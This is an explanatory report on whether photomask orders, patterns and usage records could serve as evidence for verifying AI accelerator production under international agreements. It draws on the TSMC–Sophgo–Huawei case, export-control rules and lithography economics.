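# Photomask, Reticle and Pellicle Records as Evidence of AI Chip Production

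## Masks, scanners and the question a verifier asks

A photomask, also called a mask or reticle, is a patterned plate that carries one layer of a computer chip's design. A chip factory, or fab, shines light through the plate or bounces light off it to print that layer onto a disc of silicon, then repeats this with other plates until the chip is complete. Fabs have their own reasons to track when they ordered each plate, how often they exposed it, when they cleaned it and when they replaced its protective film.

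Such records might also interest governments. Several proposals for international agreements on AI depend on counting AI accelerators, the chips built mainly for training or running AI models. A government that signed such an agreement would want a way to check another government's count.

A printing machine works with whatever design the operator loads. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes both the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor, and the Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, on 7 nm-class processes, according to the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. (Both are Huawei chips, and "7 nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation, not a measurement of any part of the chip.) When Huawei put a Chinese-made 7 nm chip in a phone, the Washington think tank CSIS reasonably took it as evidence about Chinese chipmaking in general, since the same process can make both products. For the same reason, an inspector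 who learned how many wafers SMIC printed last year would know how busy the factory was but not how production was split between phone processors and accelerators. A mask is more specific evidence because it belongs to a particular design, so a Kirin mask can't be used to print an Ascend layer.

### Printing a wafer

A wafer is a disc of silicon, 300 mm across in modern fabs. To print a layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist and loads it into a scanner, the lithography machine that projects a mask's pattern onto it. Light changes the resist wherever the pattern lets it through. A developing fluid then washes away part of the resist, and the fab etches the bare areas, implants atoms in them or fills them with metal. It strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer, building the transistors first and the wiring above them. *The Lithography Loophole*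 (2026) counts more than 80 of these lithography steps for a modern 7 nm logic chip. The report comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and argues for tighter export controls. The masks for all the layers of one design make up its mask set.

A scanner prints one rectangle of the wafer, called the exposure field, then moves the wafer and prints the next. The field measures at most about 26 by 33 mm on standard machines. The optics shrink the image fourfold, so the pattern on the mask can be as large as 104 by 132 mm. A full field covers 858 mm² and the wafer about 70,700 mm², so at most 82 full fields could fit on a wafer. The actual number is lower because rectangles can't completely fill a circle. Printing a whole wafer with one mask is called a mask pass.

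A wafer therefore needs 80 or more passes. ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce* explains that fabs in volume production spread a wafer's layers across a group of matched scanners and use a separate tool to measure how well each new layer lines up with the ones below. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC has linked two of its fabs with a bridge so that an overhead track can carry wafers between them. Any single scanner's log will hold only part of the history of each of the many products it handles.

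A verifier can learn little from a count of scanners, as some rough arithmetic shows. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese firms bought close to 90 scanners suitable for 7 nm work in 2024 alone. Each could in theory make 2.4 million passes a year by processing 275 wafers an hour, every hour of the year. Together they could make 216 million passes, enough for 2.7 million wafers at 80 passes per wafer.

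Huawei's target for 2026, according to the same report, is 1.6 million accelerator dies, a die being one chip's worth of silicon cut from the wafer. If a wafer holds 60 dies and only one in five works, which is the worst yield the institute cites for SMIC's more difficult 5 nm process, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers, or 5 percent of the ceiling. This comparison is crude because no scanner runs every hour, some of the 80 steps can run on older machines, and some of the 90 scanners presumably went to fabs that make other things. But the gap is so wide that a fab could double its accelerator output and its number of scanners would still be consistent with its declaration.

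### Two kinds of light, two kinds of mask

Advanced fabs print their fine layers with one of two kinds of light. ArF lithography uses 193 nm deep-ultraviolet light from an argon fluoride laser. The better ArF machines are immersion scanners, which hold purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. EUV lithography uses 13.5 nm extreme-ultraviolet light, which prints much finer features in a single exposure. A laser produces this light by vaporizing 50,000 droplets of tin every second.

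An ArF mask works roughly like a photographic slide. It is a plate of very pure glass, about 15 cm square, with a thin film on one face that blocks or weakens the light in the pattern of the layer. An EUV mask is a mirror, because almost every material, including glass, absorbs EUV light. A stack of about forty paired layers of molybdenum and silicon reflects the light, and a patterned absorber on top blocks it where the image should be dark. The pattern on both kinds of mask differs from a plain enlargement of the circuit. Light spreads as it passes fine features and blurs the image, and Tom's Hardware's *New chip crunch looming?* describes how mask makers distort the pattern in advance to offset this.

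A speck of dust on either type of mask can print a defect in every field of every wafer. To prevent this, the mask maker usually mounts a pellicle, a thin transparent membrane, on a frame a few millimetres above the pattern. Particles that land on the membrane are out of focus and do not print. ArF masks use a polymer film about a micrometre thick. EUV pellicles are harder to make because the light crosses the membrane twice, on the way in and on the way out, so they must be only tens of nanometres thick. Fabs have run some EUV masks without a pellicle.

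ArF light passes through the mask's glass plate and can permanently damage it, while EUV light barely reaches the glass. The evidence a mask can provide about its past therefore depends on which light the fab used, and that varies by producer.

### Who prints accelerators with which light

Most of the world's accelerators are made with EUV processes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips for AI. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and most of them use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants support. Nvidia's newer Rubin generation has moved to TSMC's 3 nm process, which also uses EUV.

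The mask set for an Nvidia accelerator contains several types of mask, because a fab uses EUV only for the finest layers and prints the others with ArF or even older light sources.

Chinese fabs, however, cannot buy EUV scanners. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC instead uses ArF immersion scanners and multiple patterning. In the simplest version, the fab divides the lines of a layer too dense to print in one exposure between two or more masks and prints them in turn, so that the second set of lines falls in the gaps left by the first. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips made this way in 2022.

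Making advanced chips without EUV takes more scanner time and money. Of the 80-odd steps in a 7 nm chip, the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV, and that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent. The extra exposures help a verifier because ArF light can permanently alter the masks it passes through. An Ascend chip made at SMIC needs more ArF masks and exposures than it would on an EUV process, and even its finest layers can leave this evidence. For an Nvidia chip, the same kind of evidence exists only for the less demanding layers.

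SemiAnalysis describes Huawei as relying mainly on SMIC for its domestic Ascend accelerators, with tens of thousands of wafers run on SMIC's 7 nm-class and 6 nm-class processes. But the American Enterprise Institute says that most of the 800,000 Ascend-class accelerators Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used a stockpile of wafers that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. Both may be right, since tens of thousands of wafers yield few good chips if most dies fail. SMIC's mask records would still have accounted for far fewer chips than Huawei shipped in 2025, even if SMIC had hidden nothing, because the stockpiled dies were made with TSMC's masks. The institute expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, so SMIC's masks should then account for a growing share of the total.

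### The precedent in reactor graphite

Nuclear inspectors have a method for a similar problem, called "nuclear archaeology", which the physicist Steve Fetter set out in 1993. Some reactors use graphite blocks to slow neutrons, and they make plutonium when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs some of those neutrons. A state can remove the fuel, extract the plutonium and understate how much it made, but the graphite stays in the reactor. The graphite contains traces of elements such as boron, and neutrons gradually change their isotopes. Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and turns into lithium, while boron-11 absorbs hardly any, so the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls as the reactor runs. Titanium changes more slowly, so it suits reactors with long histories. Inspectors drill small samples from many points in the core, measure the isotope ratios and work out how many neutrons passed through each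 point over the reactor's life. They then use a computer model of the reactor to estimate its total plutonium production.

This works because the graphite holds a lasting physical record and that record has a known link to output. An operator cannot edit the record the way he might edit a logbook. The same neutrons that change the boron also make the plutonium, in proportions that reactor physicists can calculate.

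Mask evidence would have to pass the same two tests. Exposure damage in ArF masks could provide the lasting record, and the mask pass could provide the link, because the number of fields per wafer is fixed for a given layout. One practical weakness of the analogy is that a mask would fit in a briefcase, whereas a reactor's graphite weighs hundreds of tonnes and forms part of the structure.

### What proposals for AI agreements ask of fabs

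Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have written a good deal about fabs, mostly about their machines and finished products. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors visit fabs and use the floor area or the number of lithography machines to bound how many chips a site could make. Inspectors could also check for EUV machines to learn what class of chip the site could produce. Both ideas are sound within limits, but a bound of this kind was roughly twenty times too loose in the arithmetic above. The paper also proposes that inspectors sample chips, possibly midway through production, to check that they contain any control features the agreement requires. Such a sample could show which design was on the line that day, but not what the line had printed the year before.

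*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a longer list of measures, including registering the main production facilities, documenting the custody of components along the supply chain and tracking important equipment such as EUV machines. It also proposes using inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits inside the fabs to check that a site has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorized production. Scher and Thiergart think this could be in place within a year, given political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, though they have low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates. Verification is easier because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips.

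The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts such ideas into treaty language. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of AI chip production and of "key inputs" to it. Monitoring would start at fabrication and cover logic chips, high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor), testing, packaging and assembly. Where monitoring is not feasible, production of AI chips would stop. The article leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not yet been written.

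The drafters argue in their notes that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialized circuits for matrix multiplication. This is true of finished chips, but the memory is joined to the processor only at packaging, after all the printing on the logic wafer is over. An inspector at the scanner would therefore have to recognize the design from the wafer or the mask.

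An older proposal, in Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, comes closest to monitoring the scanner itself. Baker considers a fab that declares its machines honestly but under-reports what they make. To detect this, he suggests instruments on the chip-making machines to measure production, monitoring of the fab's purchases, and continuous checks at its perimeter for undeclared shipments. An instrument that only counted wafers could not distinguish phone chips from accelerators. One that also recorded which mask was in the scanner would largely solve this problem, provided the inspectors knew which design each mask belonged to.

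*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes working with chip fabricators to judge the performance of new chips from their designs or from disassembled finished chips. The aim is to catch chips that result from banned research, which is a different task from counting chips.

None of these passages on fabs mentions photomasks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals and finds fab inspections in three and chip production tracking in six, but it has no separate category for masks. Mask records would not need a new kind of agreement, however. The Article VI annex could list masks among the key inputs, and the purchase monitoring that Baker describes would pick up mask orders wherever a fab buys its masks from an outside supplier.

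## What a mask set reveals about the chip it prints

An inspector who finds a mask in a scanner can learn what it prints from the paperwork, which links the mask to a customer and a design, or from the pattern on the plate, which shows the chip directly. Paperwork is easier to use but also easier to fake, because a fab can change a name in a database in seconds but can't change the pattern without printing a different chip.

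### From the design file to the mask

When a chip design is finished, the designer sends the fab a layout file that describes every shape on every layer. Engineers call this handover tape-out. The designer usually labels the file with a project code name. The fab then assigns the design a product code, which fab staff mostly use from then on.

Engineers at the fab or the mask shop then turn the layout into mask data. They distort the shapes to offset blurring, decide how many copies of the die to place in the exposure field, and fill the narrow streets between dies with alignment marks and test structures. If a layer needs multiple patterning, they split it into one file per mask.

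The fab then orders the masks. *Method and apparatus for tracking reticle history* (Haskins and Xia, 2007), a patent assigned to the chipmaker AMD, describes the usual exchange. The chipmaker sends the mask shop the pattern and a specification listing the features its designers most want checked. The shop makes the mask and returns a certificate of conformance recording its tests of those features. The shop can do this work without knowing who the fab's customer is or what the chip is for.

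| Record | Who creates it | What it usually identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Layout file | Chip designer | The design, often under a project code name |
| Contract and tape-out form | Designer and fab | The customer, the process and the fab's product code |
| Mask data | Fab or mask shop | Product code and layer |
| Mask order and specification | Fab | Product code, layer and quality grade |
| Mask identifier | Mask shop, in the fab's format | Product code, layer and copy, usually with a barcode |
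| Certificate of conformance | Mask shop | One mask, by its identifier |
| Usage record | Fab's production software | Mask identifier, scanner and wafers |

Only the contract and the tape-out form need to name the customer. The finished product's name may not appear in any record, since companies often choose it late, and nobody in the chain has to write down "AI accelerator". An inspector with every barcode and exposure record in the building could know that masks with a certain code had printed 40,000 wafers without knowing what chips were on them. The inspector would need the fab's own list of product codes to identify them. A merchant mask shop, which sells to many fabs, may never see that list, while a captive shop can ask the chipmaker that owns it.

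A dishonest fab could relabel a whole product by editing one row of the list, but it would have more trouble altering the records that depend on that row. In a patent, Haskins and Xia propose a database that links each mask to its design data, the scanner and settings that used it, the wafers it printed, and later measurements and yields on those wafers. If the fab claimed that an accelerator was a phone chip, the yield data would still show one large die per exposure, where a phone chip would have several small ones. The patent only describes a design, which is weaker evidence than a working installation. Haskins and Xia also note that chipmakers of the time typically did not connect mask design data to the finished chip, so an inspector shouldn't assume that every fab's old records are linked this way.

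### What the pattern shows

Die size is the easiest thing to read from a mask. An inspector can easily find the streets between dies, measure the distance between them, and divide by four to get the size on the wafer. A phone processor like the Kirin 9000S covers a little over 100 mm², and six fit in a 26 by 33 mm field. The research group Epoch AI puts the two logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 665 mm² each, so only one fits. The newer Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm², and two of these can share a field if each measures no more than 16.5 mm in one direction.

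American export rules already use die area in this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) estimates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 91 million, so the estimate is roughly 60 billion transistors for a 665 mm² die and about 10 billion for a phone chip. The rule presumes that any logic chip made on a 16 nm-class process or better is a data-centre AI chip, but a trusted packaging company can rebut this by attesting that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors, equivalent to about 330 mm² of silicon at 7 nm.

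The bureau chose the process and the transistor count because companies in the supply chain can verify them. It found performance much harder to judge, even from the design file. An inspector with a mask should expect the same difficulty, because a mask holds only one layer of that file.

Inside the die boundary, the inspector would look for repetition. The full design of Nvidia's H100, for example, contains 144 copies of one processor block. On-chip memory also stands out because it consists of fine, regular grids, while most logic looks irregular because software places its transistors. An inspector could count the blocks and measure the share of the die used for memory, but would struggle to tell whether a block mostly multiplies matrices or does something else.

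The best single clue that a mask set prints an AI chip is probably the interface to high-bandwidth memory, which the processor die must have long before packaging adds the memory. Each stack has 1,024 data lines, or 2,048 in the newest generation, whereas an ordinary graphics memory chip has 32. The wide interface occupies a strip along the die's edge and needs a dense field of contacts above it. Huawei uses memory of its own design in the Ascend 950, according to Epoch AI, so an inspector who searched only for the standard contact layout might miss a Huawei equivalent.

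Some masks in a set reveal far more about the chip than others. At 7 nm, fabs commonly print the fins that form the transistors as a nearly uniform grating, then use a separate "cut" mask to remove the unwanted parts. The grating mask can look much the same for two different chips, while the cut mask outlines the memory arrays and processor blocks. The first wiring layers also show these outlines, even when multiple patterning has divided the lines among several masks. Upper wiring layers carry mostly power and long connections and reveal less about the circuits below. The top layer, which holds the contact pads, is coarse and easy to inspect, and it shows the memory interface best. If an inspector could see only two masks, a cut mask and the pad mask would be a good choice, though a separate packaging company sometimes makes the final contacts and would then hold the pad mask.

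Several other kinds of chip share some of these features. Server processors have many repeated cores and can be very large, but they tend to devote more area to memory caches and connect to ordinary memory modules, though Intel's Xeon Max and Fujitsu's A64FX use high-bandwidth memory. Network switches can fill nearly the whole exposure field, but they have many high-speed data ports along their edges and fewer large compute blocks. Some router chips use high-bandwidth memory to queue data. The test can also miss real accelerators, such as Groq's first chip, which relied on on-chip memory and had no high-bandwidth memory interface.

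Gaming GPUs are the hardest chips to distinguish from data-centre GPUs, because the two use much the same processor blocks. Nvidia's AD102 die has 76 billion transistors on about 609 mm² and connects to ordinary graphics memory. Nvidia sells it in both the RTX 4090 gaming card and the L40 data-centre card, and the masks cannot show how many dies went into each.

### When one set doesn't mean one product

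Chip companies often sell one die under several names. Epoch AI reports that the two versions of the Ascend 950, the 950PR and the 950DT, share the same compute die. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and the 950DT has 4. An agreement that limited memory bandwidth could treat them differently, but a mask inspector could not help enforce it.

Nvidia used the same flexibility after the first American chip controls in 2022. In China it sold the A800 and H800, which were A100 and H100 dies with slower connections to other chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that they were close enough in performance to the originals to remove almost all demand for smuggling. The US government banned their sale to China in October 2023. For about a year, the same set of masks could print both a banned chip and a version that Nvidia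 could legally sell in China.

Masks therefore give a count of dies, and converting that into a count of products requires packaging records. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's 2025 shipments at 805,000 Ascend units, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Each 910C contains two of the dies used in the 910B, which has only one. If all the other units had one die each, the 805,000 units contained about 1.46 million dies.

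Chiplets, small dies that a company combines with others in one package, complicate this further. AMD has used the same processor chiplet in desktop and server products, and put three of them in the MI300A, which also contains GPU chiplets for AI and scientific computing. An inspector would do better to count the GPU chiplets, since their masks are used to make accelerators and the processor chiplet's masks are mostly used for other products.

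One product can also have two mask sets. SemiAnalysis' shipment figures, for example, include dies from both TSMC and SMIC. Their processes differ, so a chip designer must adapt the layout and order new masks before moving production from one to the other. An inspector who had learned to recognise the TSMC version would have to look for similar blocks and interfaces in the SMIC version, because the two layouts would not match exactly.

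Revisions cause a milder version of the problem. Designers scatter spare transistors across a chip so they can fix mistakes later by rewiring them. Such a fix may need new masks for only a few wiring layers, and the fab keeps using the old masks for everything else. An order for five masks could therefore be for a fix to an existing product. An inspector would have to record which masks went into each version instead of expecting a complete new set every time.

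A mask can also hold more than one design. Fabs run shared wafers for prototypes, where several customers divide the exposure field and split the cost of the masks. Each exposure prints a few test chips for every customer, and the proportion of each design stays fixed unless the operator blocks off part of the field. Hiding volume production of a large die this way is expensive, because every exposure wastes wafer space on the other designs.

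For low-volume products, a mask maker may instead put several layers of one design on the same mask. The scanner's shutters expose one layer's section at a time. This saves masks but needs more exposures per wafer, and it works only for dies small enough to leave room for another layer. A 665 mm² die fills more than three quarters of the field, so no second layer fits beside it. Two layers of a 400 mm² die might share a mask, so an inspector of Ascend 950 production would have to check the layout before assuming that each mask held only one layer.

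### The Sophgo order

The best real-world test of comparing chip orders with mask patterns came from TSMC. The company made Huawei's original Ascend 910 until 2020, when American rules barred fabs that used US technology from supplying Huawei with advanced chips. According to a Reuters investigation summarised by TechSpot, Huawei then gave its chip design to Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which submitted it to TSMC as its own order. Sophgo had ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines, and was not subject to the restrictions on Huawei.

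TSMC recorded Sophgo as the customer and printed the masks' pattern as it would have for anyone. The dies went to China. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) blame weak vetting of end customers.

In 2024 the Canadian teardown firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made the die, which earlier reports had credited to SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* notes that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the Ascend 910 that TSMC had once made for Huawei. PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered* reports that TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US Commerce Department and then stopped shipping to Sophgo after a comparison matched the die to Sophgo's design. Sophgo said it had obeyed the law and had no direct business relationship with Huawei, and it sent TSMC a report to support this.

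Estimates of the volume grew. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues wrote of thousands of wafers, which they considered small compared with SMIC's output. CSIS later reported more than two million dies, citing government officials, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* repeats that figure. A Reuters report of April 2025, carried in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), gave a figure of nearly three million. Heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* attributes that estimate to Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation. SemiAnalysis estimated more than 2.9 million. A wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of this size, so 2.9 million dies would take at least 36,000 wafers even if every die worked.

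The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, as Verdict notes. TSMC had said in October 2024 that it had no indication it was under investigation, but by April 2025 Reuters' sources said it could be fined $1 billion or more, since the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) adds that it was unclear how or when the matter would end. The dies continued to turn up in new products, and in October 2025 TechInsights found TSMC-made dies in several samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

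A mask pattern shows the chip's actual design even when the order names the wrong customer. Huawei could hide behind Sophgo in TSMC's contract, but it could not disguise the die without giving up the chip it wanted. TSMC had the pattern from the start, yet it printed tens of thousands of wafers with it, and nobody stopped the order until an outside laboratory found the die in a finished accelerator. Mask patterns are therefore of little use as evidence unless somebody examines them and has something to compare them with.

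TSMC may have had grounds for suspicion earlier. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security told fabs to treat any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. The Huawei die has about 60 billion transistors by the bureau's later formula. TSMC also presumably kept design data from the original Ascend 910. The two dies were similar but not identical, so TSMC might have found the match by searching for similar blocks, but not by searching for an exact copy.

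The bureau has since moved away from reading designs. It gave several reasons in its January 2025 rule: customers may misstate what a chip can do, contracts may forbid a fab to analyse the design file, and a customer can order a modest die and have another company package it into a more powerful chip. At TSMC's 7 nm density, for example, one Ascend 950 die would have about 36 billion transistors and a pair would have 73 billion. The rule favours designers that the government has vetted, and in April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave companies until the end of the year to apply for that status.

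A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It narrows the ways a fab can clear a chip from an unvetted designer (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Until then, TSMC could check the computing power of certain Chinese designs and decide for itself whether they fell under the controls. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TSMC can no longer do this for the affected customers and now examines their owners, packaging companies and shipping routes. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) also describes the end of fabs' reliance on the customer's own specifications.

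This makes sense for an exporter that can refuse doubtful business. It would not help a treaty inspector at SMIC, who would still have to identify the die to work out how many accelerators a known Chinese customer received.

### Checking a mask without learning the design

Chip companies will not want foreign inspectors to study their masks. A mask contains the designer's layout, and the distortions in its pattern reveal some of what the fab knows about printing well. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect firms and their governments to intensely resist any inspection of advanced chip production that could expose such secrets.

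They are also pessimistic about checking finished chips, because they know of no way to image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip, or to prove that two chips are identical. A mask avoids much of this difficulty because it holds one layer, its features are four times larger than on the wafer, and its pattern lies on the surface, where an instrument can scan it without damage. Because mask makers hold both the mask and its design file, they can already scan the mask and compare the images with the design data to find defects far smaller than anything an inspector would need to see.

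A fab could use cryptographic hashes to let inspectors check a mask against a declared design while keeping nearly all of the design secret. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The fab would divide each layer of the design into small squares, add a secret random number to each square's data so that nobody could guess its contents from the hash, and give the inspectors the list of hashes. With squares 0.1 mm on a side, a 665 mm² die has about 66,500 of them. When the inspectors later found a mask that supposedly belonged to this design, they would pick ten squares at random. The fab would reveal the data for those ten, the inspectors would check the data against the hashes, and an instrument would compare it with the same places on the mask. The inspectors would see less than 0.02% of the layer. If the mask were for a different chip, and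 half its squares matched anyway because they were blank or held standard memory, all ten would match only about once in a thousand tries.

This method's weakness is that it only ties a mask to a file. If the fab had declared an accelerator's file as a network switch's, every square would still match. The inspectors would need some independent way to tell what kind of chip the file describes.

Inspectors could learn some of this from a deliberately limited view of the mask. Harack and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have often measured an object's outside dimensions or examined it under a shroud. For a mask, the equivalent might be a cover with windows over the streets and die edges, held clear of the delicate surface. It would show die size, dies per field and possibly the memory interface. A blurred image of the whole field could also show how many repeated blocks there are while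 hiding the circuits inside them. This ought to distinguish a phone chip from an Ascend die easily, but it would be much less useful for distinguishing an accelerator from an unusual server processor.

If a product is on open sale, inspectors could buy one and send it to a laboratory like TechInsights, and the laboratory's images of one layer would then serve as the reference for the mask. This analysis destroys chips. Harack and colleagues worry about such destruction because a state might want to use the chips it has checked, or might fear a hidden alteration in the ones it has not. Those concerns matter little when an inspector only wants to know whether a mask prints the network switch that its label claims. The method would not work for a product that its maker never sells openly.

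A more ambitious approach would put the mask images and the reference design into a sealed computer that reported only whether they matched. Harack and colleagues describe the general technique, called confidential computing, in which both sides can review the comparison program but neither can see the other's data. They warn that a capable state might find flaws in it, and that the version in Nvidia's Hopper chips is not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Both sides would also have to trust the camera, since the comparison would prove nothing if the mask images had been substituted.

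Some parts of such a check have already been done in practice. Mask makers compare patterns with files every day, and TechInsights recognised a TSMC die in a Huawei product well enough for TSMC to trace the order. But Harack and colleagues treat checking advanced chip production without exposing its secrets as a problem that engineers have yet to solve. The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union also needed new inspection equipment, and work on that equipment had begun years before the signing.

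## What mask orders say about production volume

An inspector who has matched a mask set to an accelerator still doesn't know how many the fab made with it. The mask order is the earliest record that might help, since a fab can't print a layer until someone has made the mask for it. The order is good evidence of when a product began, but weak evidence of production volume.

### Who holds the order

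Mask orders for most accelerators probably never leave the chipmaker. TSMC and SMIC both make masks in their own "captive" shops, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations* (2025) reports that such shops make most EUV masks. The industry association SEMI put worldwide mask sales at $5.56 billion in 2024, but panellist Chan-Uk Jeon thought this figure somewhat underrepresented the captive shops. Jeon used to manage Samsung's captive shop and is now chief technology officer of Tekscend Photomask (2025), which describes itself as the world's largest merchant supplier. If the industry has trouble counting captive masks, a foreign inspector would have little hope of counting them from outside.

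A merchant shop's books are harder for a fab to alter. The American company Photronics has eleven plants, including three in Taiwan and two in China, and sold to about 636 customers in its 2025 fiscal year, according to Photronics' *Form 10-K* (2025). It receives their designs in confidence, so an inspector would need the customer's consent or a government order to see the records. Photronics also uses "high-end" for any chip mask at 28 nm or below, so a high-end order in its accounts could be for a chip far too old to interest the inspector. Its chief technology officer, Christopher Progler, speaks of merchant EUV supply as something the industry still has to cultivate, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*

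Chipmakers sometimes make some of their masks in-house and buy others from merchant shops. Photronics says that most captive manufacturers maintain business and technology relationships with merchant shops, and TrendForce reports that Samsung has decided to outsource some of its mask production. Every wafer needs every mask in the set, so an inspector could date the product from a merchant's record of a single layer. The coarse layers are the easiest to outsource, and they include the revealing contact-pad layer.

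When a chipmaker's captive shop makes the whole mask set, the best outside record may be the sale of mask blanks, the coated plates that the shop patterns into masks. Photronics buys its blanks mainly from Japanese and South Korean suppliers. A supplier could tell an inspector how many blanks it delivered to a shop, and the shop can't have made more masks than that without another source or a stockpile. But blanks are sold before they are patterned, so the sales records don't show which chips they were used for. A large captive shop makes masks for many designs, and an extra 90 plates for an undeclared accelerator could easily pass as ordinary spoilage.

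### How many masks, and what they cost

Cutress (2019), *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, estimates that TSMC's original 7 nm process, which did not use EUV, needed about 90 to 95 masks per chip. The 5 nm process cut this to 75 or 80, because one EUV mask can replace four or five others. Scotten Jones, a process-cost analyst, put the 5 nm number nearer 70, according to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. The 5 nm process uses EUV for up to 14 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*.

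TSMC has had two quite different 3 nm processes. The first used about 25 EUV layers, and its more widely adopted successor, N3E, uses 19, according to Patel and Ahmad (2022), *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*

Prices are less certain, because captive shops don't publish them. In *EUV Mask Technology and Economics* (2017), Bryan Kasprowicz of Photronics assumed $500,000 for an EUV mask, $165,000 for an immersion ArF mask and $65,000 for a mask used with older or dry machines. The lithographer Harry Levinson told the 2025 panel that an EUV mask costs around six times as much as an optical one, which would make it about $1 million if the immersion price has held. The table applies these prices to the mask counts and assumes that a 3 nm set has about 60 non-EUV masks, roughly as many as a 5 nm set.

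| Process | EUV masks | ArF and older masks | Cost of EUV masks | Cost of the others | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm without EUV | 0 | 90–95 | none | $6–16 million | $6–16 million |
| 5 nm | up to 14 | 56–66 | $7–14 million | $4–11 million | $11–25 million |
| 3 nm (N3E) | 19 | about 60 | $9.5–19 million | $4–10 million | $13–29 million |

Published estimates of the total cost of a mask set are broadly similar. In 2016, AMD's technology chief put a 7 nm set at $8–10 million, according to Baas's lecture slides *Photomasks*. SemiAnalysis puts it above $10 million and expects 3 nm sets to approach $40 million. Levinson cites $10–20 million for a highly complex logic design. The SemiAnalysis figure for 3 nm looks high for N3E, but less so for the first version of the 3 nm process, whose six extra EUV masks could bring the total to about $35 million.

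SMIC can't use EUV to reduce its mask count. Cutress estimates that TSMC's 5 nm process might have needed more than 110 masks without EUV, and SMIC's 5 nm-class chips may need a similar number. An unusually large mask set with no EUV masks would be a fair sign of an advanced chip made in China, even before an inspector had seen the patterns.

### Dating a product

The mask maker Photronics typically ships between one day and three weeks after an order, though some chip masks take two or three months. Customers sometimes want the masks for the first several layers within 24 hours of sending the design data, because a fab can start printing wafers while the later masks are still being made.

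The wafers take much longer. Kasprowicz says a 14 nm-class wafer takes at least three months from start to delivery, and a 7 nm wafer has more layers to print. Finished accelerators reach customers about ten weeks after the wafers are complete, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-component estimates. If a fab ordered the first masks for a new accelerator on 1 March, an inspector should expect no finished wafers before June and no sales before the middle of August. Sales in May would mean the fab had an earlier set of masks or the date was wrong.

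Volume production usually starts even later. Kasprowicz allows nine to twelve months for prototypes, testing and qualification after the design is finished. Some chips fail at this stage and never go into production, but their mask orders look the same as those for successful products.

### Why the order barely measures volume

Masks are reusable, unlike resist and silicon. The same set can print ten test wafers or several hundred thousand production wafers, with replacements for masks that wear out. *Form 10-K* states that demand for masks depends mainly on design activity, and that higher chip sales don't necessarily lead to higher mask sales. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips built from chiplets, treats masks as a cost that doesn't depend on production volume.

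Mask purchases can be a misleading guide to production volume, as the recent move to 3 nm shows. AI chip suppliers moved from 4 nm to 3 nm between late 2025 and 2026, according to LaPedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*. Each design that moved needed a new mask set, whether its maker planned to sell more chips than before or fewer.

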